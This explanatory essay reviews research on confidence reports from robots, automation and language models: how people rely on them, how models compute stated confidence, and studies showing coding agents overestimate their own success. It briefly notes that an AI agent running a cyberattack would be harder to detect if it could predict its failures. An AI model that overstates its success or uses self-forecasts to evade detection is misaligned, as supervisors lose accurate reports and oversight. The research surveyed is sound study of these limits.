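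Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed observed that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. This is good evidence for the third premise, since the words themselves seem to have changed people's reliance. It is also a warning, because people did not reliably notice when a report was worthless, though they had only about four tasks with reports to find out.

The effect of the middle word, "fair", appears to come entirely from random reports. When the researchers analysed the computed reports separately, their statistics covered four words, and the comparisons they list do not include "fair". The finding that people treat "fair" like "good" is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a robot that accurately reported middling confidence.

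The experiment provides weaker evidence for the fourth premise than its design allowed, because the researchers left the random reports out of their tests of task outcomes and trust. They compared computed reports only with no report, so they did not test whether accurate information improved results more than an arbitrary sentence. Israelsen and colleagues state that another 2022 paper by the same three researchers, *"I'm Confident This Will End Poorly"*, also compared computed with random reports and had findings similar to those of the truck experiment.

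Participants sometimes let the robot drive even when it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest looking for a bias towards automation, but the bonus rules could explain this more simply. Letting the robot drive carried no penalty, and a person could take over when a crater came into view.

### Reports during a task on a real robot

Supervisors may behave differently when a mistake can damage a real machine. Israelsen and colleagues list the 2024 work by Conlon and colleagues among the human studies with similar findings, because people could see the physical consequences of success and failure. But Conlon and colleagues describe the human part as a small demonstration, in which a robot updated its confidence during the task and reported it in words so that a supervisor could decide whether to take control. Such a demonstration can show that a report is available in time to act on,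 but measuring an improvement requires a comparison with supervisors who have no report.

Publicity sometimes leaves out whether a robot's self-assessments were tested with people. *Draper Teaches Robots to Build Trust with Humans*, a press release from the US engineering laboratory Draper, states that people find it easier to trust a robot that assesses itself. The release mentions no test with people and describes a study in which a simulated drone forecast its own success on a reconnaissance mission.

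A longer experiment could also show how supervisors respond to failures. An unexpected failure can make a supervisor reluctant to use a robot again, even for tasks it does well. McGinley and Ahmed proposed a study of a lunar rover in which supervisors could open a confidence score to see the predicted results behind it. They expected supervisors to lose less trust in a rover that failed after reporting low confidence if they could see that several obstacles were hard to avoid. If this is right, the benefit of a report may appear only over many tasks.

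### Earlier experiments with pilots, drivers and optimisers

Researchers tested displays of machine confidence well before the truck experiment. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied a system that helped pilots detect and deal with ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots flew a series of approaches in a simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the others saw its confidence change during the flight.

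The pilots who received changing confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the system's accuracy better. Both groups knew something about the system's reliability, so the advantage came from knowing when to doubt it. This makes the comparison more demanding than one against pilots with no such information.

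*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) describes a test of 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of the car's uncertainty about its ability to drive. On average, those drivers took control faster when necessary than the other group, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the car less. A manufacturer that judged the display by stated trust would have rejected it, even though it improved the response that mattered most for safety. The extra time spent looking away is a benefit only if the car's warnings are dependable, because a car that failed to recognise black ice would not warn a driver who was looking elsewhere.

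A display can also raise trust in software that performs poorly. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, tested this at Monash University with software that plans routes and schedules for electricians. One version found nearly the best plans and another returned plans 30 per cent worse. Some participants saw the intermediate plans and their quality while the software worked. This significantly increased trust in the poor version but not in the good one.

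A steadily improving plan probably looks more impressive than it is. Suppose the software starts with a 300-kilometre route and gradually cuts it to 130 kilometres. A progress display shows the user a reduction of more than half, but not that a 100-kilometre route exists, because it compares the software only with its earlier attempts. The user needs a comparison with a trusted planner, which a solver-quality score provides.

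In a second experiment, participants could change the plans themselves, by hand or with the software's help. This made their trust significantly better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched the software's quality. A user who can shorten a route by swapping two appointments has direct evidence that the original plan was poor. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend letting people modify the results. A dispatcher with time to spare could similarly test a different departure time, but she could not do this for 30 trucks that are due to leave in a minute.

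### The supervisor needs a better alternative

A warning is useful only if the supervisor can do something better than let the machine continue. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 cases. It is right on 63 of the 70 cases where it reports high confidence and on 17 of the 30 where it reports low confidence. A person working alone would also get 80 right. She reads the confidence scores correctly, accepts the 70 confident answers and decides the other 30 herself.

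If she is right on 17 of those 30, the joint result is still 80. She has relied on the classifier exactly when she should, but she finds the same cases difficult. If she is right on 24 of them, the joint result rises to 87. The gain is

flagged cases × (person's success rate on them − machine's success rate on them)

which in this case is 30 × (0.80 − 0.57), or about 7. Any extra time or cost of her own work has to come out of this gain.

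In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict incomes with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that joint accuracy may also depend on whether people know enough that the AI does not. Displaying the AI's confidence more clearly would not have helped people who had no better answer than the AI's.

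In the robot experiment, participants had such an advantage because debris did not affect them when they steered. In the truck experiment, the alternative was to cancel, for which the researchers set a penalty of 0.25 points. With that penalty, cancelling was better than approving any run with less than a 37.5 per cent chance of success. If the penalty had been a full point, the same as for a capture, no report could have improved the score, because approving would never have been worse than cancelling. A real bakery might lose a regular customer when it cancels a wedding order, so the benefit measured in the experiment may not apply there.

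The report must also change some decisions. If every map had given the truck at least an even chance, the supervisors should have approved every run. A forecast of 60 per cent instead of 90 might have made them more nervous but should not have changed their decisions.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) note that people often can't tell from a machine's confidence value when to trust its prediction. They argue that there is a limit to how useful these values can be, even to rational decision-makers, and that this limit depends on how well the machine's confidence fits the person's own.

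Suppose the truck's software gives each of 20 runs a 70 per cent chance of success and 14 succeed, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The dispatcher feels hopeful about ten of these runs because they are short, and doubtful about the other ten. But the gang prefers to wait on short routes, so only 5 of the hopeful runs succeed, compared with 9 of the doubtful ones. She would naturally favour the runs where she and the software are both optimistic, which are more likely to fail. Calibration on average doesn't prevent this. To prevent it, the software would have to take account of what she already believes, or at least of the features she uses to judge a route.

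### When the machine is too confident or not confident enough

People tend to follow reports without noticing whether they are accurate, so an inaccurate report can be worse than none. The table shows how much worse for the invented set of 30 runs, assuming that the supervisor believes the forecast and approves every run with a forecast above 0.375.

| Forecasts for the easy and hard runs | Runs approved | Average total points |
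|---|---|---|
| No forecast, and she approves everything | All 30 | 0 |
| Accurate: 0.80 and 0.20 | The 15 easy ones | +5.25 |
| Overconfident: 0.95 and 0.50 | All 30 | 0 |
| Underconfident: 0.35 and 0.05 | None | −7.5 |
| Random, favourable half the time | 15, easy and hard alike | −3.75 |

The overconfident forecasts do no harm here only because she would have approved every run anyway. If she had been able to spot some of the hard runs on the map, the forecasts would have led her to approve them instead of cancelling them. With the underconfident forecasts, she does 7.5 points worse than with no forecast.

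Both sets of forecasts still rank the easy runs above the hard ones, so the company could correct them by comparing past forecasts with results. Overconfidence is easier to discover, because the supervisor approves runs on which the truck then gets caught. Underconfidence can go unnoticed unless the company sends out some trucks despite low forecasts.

The random forecasts contain no information that the company could recover. Software whose model is no longer related to what happens on the roads could produce similar forecasts, and a supervisor could not tell from the screen, so the robot experiment's finding about random reports matters outside the laboratory. Unless supervisors see how earlier forecasts turned out, someone else has to be responsible for the indicator's accuracy.

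### From online tasks to working supervisors

The participants in the truck and robot experiments did short simulated tasks online, for small payments and with explicit rules. A professional dispatcher knows her roads and customers, which might make a report less useful to her or help her use it better. She also works with the same software for months, so she has more time to notice when its reports are wrong.

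Reports may also change a supervisor's workload. The truck experiment found no noticeable effect on decision time, but its supervisors had nothing else to do between decisions. In the robot experiment, an unfavourable report led people to steer more themselves. That is easy with one robot, but someone supervising ten cannot take over from four at once. Conlon and colleagues point out that giving a capable robot too little autonomy creates unnecessary work for its supervisor. Researchers should therefore measure how long supervisors spend on manual control and record any tasks they neglect as a result.

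A delivery company could run a suitable trial at little cost. The software would compute a forecast for every run but show it to the dispatchers only on randomly chosen shifts. The company would then compare captures, late deliveries and cancellations between shifts with and without visible forecasts. If reports cut captures from 15 to 10 per cent of scheduled runs, the company would need about 700 runs with reports and 700 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 30 runs a day, that would take about seven weeks, or somewhat longer if runs on the same shift tend to succeed or fail together. The company would also have to count the cancelled runs that would have succeeded, because dispatchers can reduce captures simply by cancelling more runs.

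## How language models report their own confidence

The truck's software can simulate deliveries, including ones in which the gang catches the truck, and the evaluator can compare each simulated result with the standard. A language model has no such simulator. It is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Engineers can make it answer the same question a thousand times, but the answers aren't marked right or wrong. The engineers therefore have to build a confidence score from other quantities and test it on questions whose answers they know.

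### Four sources of a confidence score

Suppose the dispatcher asks a chatbot when the night-time ban on lorries in the old town begins, and it answers "10 pm". Engineers could get a confidence score for that answer from the probabilities of its words, the agreement between repeated answers, the network's internal activity, or the chatbot's own statement of its confidence.

A language model computes word probabilities as it writes an answer. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, scaled a model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D to add up to 1. If the raw values are 0.36, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.80, the confidence in A is 0.36/0.80 = 0.45.

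Confidence is harder to compute for open questions. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words penalises long answers, since ten words at 0.95 each give only 0.60. Engineers can average over the length, but the probability is still split between answers that mean the same thing, such as "10 pm" and "22:00". They can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the word "true" as a measure of confidence.

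To measure how much a model's answers agree, engineers ask it the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They then group the answers by meaning and compute the share in the largest group.

A classifier uses the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units compute while it processes text. Engineers record the activations for many questions with known answers and train a simple program to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

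P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

The last method is to ask the model how sure it is. The model writes "95%" the way it writes any other text, one fragment at a time. Researchers and companies use this stated confidence widely, partly because most deployed models do not reveal their word probabilities, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026).

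For the lorry question, the four methods might give these invented results:

| Source | Result for "10 pm" | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.74 | How probable this wording was | Access to the probabilities |
| Repeated answers | 8 of 10 agree | How consistently the model gives this answer | Several runs and a way to match meanings |
| Classifier | 0.55 | How much the activations resemble those behind past right answers | Access to the activations and many marked answers |
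| Stated confidence | "95% sure" | What the model writes when asked | Only a question |

The dispatcher might read any of these numbers as the probability that the ban starts at ten. Only the classifier learned from answers marked right or wrong, and even its 0.55 is reliable only if the lorry question resembles the questions it learned from.

### Why eight out of ten is not 80 per cent

Suppose the town moved the start of the ban to 9 pm last month, after the model's training ended. Eight of the sampled answers are 10 pm and two are 11 pm, so all ten are wrong. More samples would not help, because they all depend on the same outdated documents.

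Agreement among a model's sampled answers would be much stronger evidence if the answers were independent. If ten advisers each had a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they erred independently, an eight-to-two majority would be right 99.4 per cent of the time. Ten samples from one model tend to share errors, so the same majority among them is weaker evidence.

Agreement among the samples also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. If a model at the standard temperature of 1 gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, halving the temperature changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and doubling it changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. At a temperature of zero, all ten samples would normally be the same. An engineer can raise the agreement from 8 in 10 to 10 in 10 by lowering the temperature, without giving the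 model any new information.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If eight of them agree, the model's long-run rate of giving that answer could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

Engineers need a record of the model's past answers to convert agreement between samples into a chance of being right. If the record has 200 similar questions on which eight of ten samples agreed, and the majority answer was right on 130, the best estimate for the next such question is 65 per cent. The same method works for stated confidence. If the model was right on 140 of the 200 questions for which it stated 95 per cent, its "95%" corresponds to about a 70 per cent chance of being right. These estimates would still mislead engineers about the lorry ban unless the record included questions about rules that had recently changed.

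### Where the stated percentage comes from

A model could learn to write "95% sure" only because people write such phrases after certain kinds of answers. The percentage would then reflect a style of writing rather than any calculation about this answer. Researchers have tested this possibility by intervening in the network while it produces the percentage.

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly studied the company's own Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The model gave an answer and then rated its confidence on a scale of verbal categories. Its ratings were fairly good, with an AUC of 0.71 and an average gap of 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

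The researchers found that a confidence signal appeared at the line break right after the answer, before the model reached the position where it had to write its rating. In one test, they copied the activations at that line break from an answer with a low confidence rating to the same place after an answer with a high rating. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Swapping activations between two answers with high ratings had much less effect, so the drop did not come merely from disturbing the network.

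The signal contained information beyond the word probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38 per cent. Interfering with the network just before it chose its answer did not affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small 24B. They consider this mechanism dominant but not necessarily the only one.

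There is good evidence that a stated percentage can depend on something inside the model, but that internal signal may be poor at predicting whether an answer is correct. In Gemma 3 27B, the average word probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better (AUC 0.75) than the stated confidence did.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) shows a wider gap in Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. Linear probes could predict both the model's accuracy and its stated confidence from the activations, but the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was below 0.04. In a comparison of high and low cases, the similarity depended on the prompt. It was +0.26 when the model only had to state its confidence and −0.63 when it had to solve the problem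 and state its confidence in the same reply.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which probes reached an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the model's stated confidence was close to chance. The network contained usable information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. A company with access to the activations could therefore predict errors better with a probe than by asking the model. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information. Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence even at positions where interventions had no effect on what the model wrote.

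Models' behaviour also provides evidence about their stated confidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models paid tasks and asked for a probability of success and a decision to accept or decline. The stated probabilities strongly predicted the decisions, which suggests that the probabilities were more than a way of speaking.

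### What users think the model knows

Most chatbot users don't see these scores and judge an answer by its wording. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, showed that this worked poorly with models from 2023 and 2024. The 301 participants each saw 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers were to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects that few participants knew.

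| Model and questions | AUC of the model's word probabilities | AUC of the participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

(The paper calls the last model GPT-4o, but the version named in its methods is the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

The models' probabilities predicted whether an answer was correct well above chance, while the participants, who saw only the explanations, did little better than guessing. Participants also generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. The models got only 50 to 63 per cent of these questions right because the researchers had chosen them to cover the whole range of model confidence. Users would overestimate accuracy less on everyday questions, which the models would answer correctly more often.

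The table covers the 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations. The other 179 saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in expressed confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers when the explanations were long than when they were short, and least confident when there were no reasons. The longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could be due to chance.

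A fuller explanation does not necessarily help users rely on a chatbot appropriately. Asking a model to sound unsure can also lead it to give false reasons for doubt. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When researchers prompted it to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

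Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the word probabilities, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the model's confidence was low. They kept only the responses whose wording already matched. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a chatbot that hedged this consistently, so the benefit might be larger in practice, once people learned that the hedges reflected the model's confidence.

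The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 participants, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. All of them could follow links or search the web for a better answer, and most saw responses from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For two groups, half of the engine's responses contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

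People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the engine, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. The general wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

The researchers placed the hedges in this experiment at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one. If people had simply rejected hedged answers, they would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. The hedges probably helped because they made people check. With a search engine that is right 95 per cent of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

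The exact words make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the share of cases in which people relied on an answer that began with a particular phrase:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
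| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is not. People treated "I'm not sure" almost as if the model had given no answer. If a model is right on 60 per cent of the answers it introduces with that phrase, its users disregard many correct answers.

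*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested where to mark uncertainty in an answer, comparing marks on individual words, marks on the relations that the answer asserts, and one rating for the whole answer. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without making them better at detecting its errors. Marks on relations did not change how often people agreed, but people who saw them clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information.

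Kim and colleagues found almost the opposite with first-person hedges. Readers may assume that somebody has already checked what a detailed display shows, but take "I'm not sure" as a reason to check for themselves. If so, the display is safe only when its marks are accurate.

### Coding agents that predict their own success

Language models now also work as agents that edit files, run commands and work through many steps. Like the dispatcher, a supervisor who asks such an agent to fix a software fault needs a forecast of whether the fix will work. She needs it before she assigns the task, while the agent is working and when it submits the fix.

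*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts made at all three stages on 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Three models attempted the tasks, and separate runs of the same models estimated the chance of success. These runs could read the files but not run the code. Before the work, they saw only the task and the existing program. During it, they saw the steps so far, and afterwards they saw the proposed change. In one version of the final review, they were instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

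| Average forecast of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Tasks that actually succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |

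Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the falling figures in the middle rows do not show growing realism. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell by 46 points on successes and 38 on failures. A supervisor who stopped the agent when its forecast dropped would have stopped many runs that were going to succeed.

Reading the finished change did not help either. For all three models, the AUC was slightly higher before the work (0.53 to 0.64) than after it (0.51 to 0.58), although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85 per cent chance of success to a neat one-line fix that failed. The reviewer told to find bugs traced the program further, found that a later step would drop the new information, and gave the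 fix a 25 per cent chance.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the forecasts for good and bad changes by almost the same amount, so the company could have achieved more by adjusting the ordinary forecasts to match past results. With the other two, it lowered the forecasts for bad changes more, which is the desired effect, but the evidence for this is weak. Looking for bugs also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

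Even the best of these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. The practical danger is accepting work without reading it. Suppose a company merges every change with a forecast of at least 70 per cent. On average, 72 of every 100 changes in this experiment were faulty, and the ordinary review gave 72 per cent of those faulty changes a forecast of at least 70 per cent. For every 100 changes submitted, the company would merge about 52 faulty ones, or about 32 if the reviewers had looked for bugs first.

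A second model's opinion is of limited use because models can make the same mistakes. Before starting work, three models from different companies were similarly optimistic. In 87 per cent of cases they all agreed on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44 per cent of tasks, and 38 per cent of the shared predictions were correct.

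Barkan and colleagues asked working agents how confident they were after every action, on 499 tasks from the easier benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All ten models were overconfident, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models with extra reasoning time before each reply did no better than those without it. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5 in the other study fell. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who made the judgment, since an agent rating its own progress judges steps it chose, while a reviewer reads them from outside.

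*Blind Spots* (October 2026) reports that newer models also overestimate their success. The models read descriptions of tasks for a computer's command line and estimated their chance of success before taking any action. On an easier and a harder set of tasks, respectively, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. The models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

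A gap of 13 points is much smaller than the 35 to 77 points that Kaddour and colleagues found for estimates made before the work. The smaller gap may reflect a better model or easier tasks, because a model that succeeds on most tasks has less room for overconfidence. Only a test of several models on tasks matched for difficulty could separate the effect of the model from that of the tasks.

### Asking about effort

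In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales: confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to their goals. The scales come from psychological theories of how people appraise a situation. The researchers say a model's effort rating may predict failure, but they do not claim that the model feels effort.

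Effort and ability were usually better predictors than confidence, while pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance added little. On average, the best single rating had an AUC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence did. This somewhat overstates the likely gain, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, but effort was the best predictor so often that chance is an unlikely explanation. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks. Ability and confidence were better than effort for recalling facts, which makes sense because a wrong date takes no more work to produce than a right one.

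The effort a model reported still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for the length of the question and answer and for outside ratings of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks. Both results suggest that the rating reflects something about the model as well as the question.

The paper also describes effort as less overoptimistic than confidence, but this claim is harder to interpret because effort is not a probability. The researchers had to convert the effort ratings into estimates of success to compare them with accuracy, and a different conversion would give a different level of optimism. An engineer can get a probability by fitting the ratings to past results. Averaging the seven ratings gave worse predictions than confidence alone, but a model trained on marked answers to combine the ratings gave better ones.

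### Declining a task

A forecast can also help the agent itself, if it can turn down tasks it would fail. In an experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model earned $1 for each task it accepted and solved, and lost $1 for each it accepted and failed. It saw nine tasks one at a time, along with the results of those it had already accepted. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so a model that accepted every task would break even.

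Most models accepted too many tasks because they overestimated their chances of success, though their decisions were roughly sensible given those estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, learned from its failures to accept only about half the tasks and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned close to nothing. Sonnet 3.5 improved by starting to use its existing ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, which did not itself get better. If an agent accepts the half of the tasks it considers most promising and succeeds on 65 per cent of them, it earns an average of 15 cents per task offered.

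Barkan and colleagues point out that an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack would be more dangerous if it could predict which of its actions would fail, because each failure risks detection. Models' overconfidence currently limits this risk.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline difficult questions. The table shows the percentage of the remaining questions that each model answered correctly.

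| Instruction | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 28.2 | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| Decline if you wish | 32.2 | 44.4 | 52.5 |
| Assess your confidence first | 35.2 | 45.7 | 52.8 |
| Assess the effort first | 39.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Assess confidence, effort and ability first | 41.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 |

Declining the right questions doesn't explain all of the improvement. The paper also scores how well each model chose what to decline. A model with DeepSeek's score, in the last row, would have reached only about 47 per cent even if it had never declined a question it could have answered. Unless the scoring left out some answers, the instruction to assess itself probably changed some of DeepSeek's answers too.

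Gemini's figures barely change. The ratings it gave before answering helped predict which questions it would get wrong, more so when it assessed effort and ability, but it rarely declined those questions. A company using this model would do better to set its own cutoff for the ratings and send any question below it to a person.
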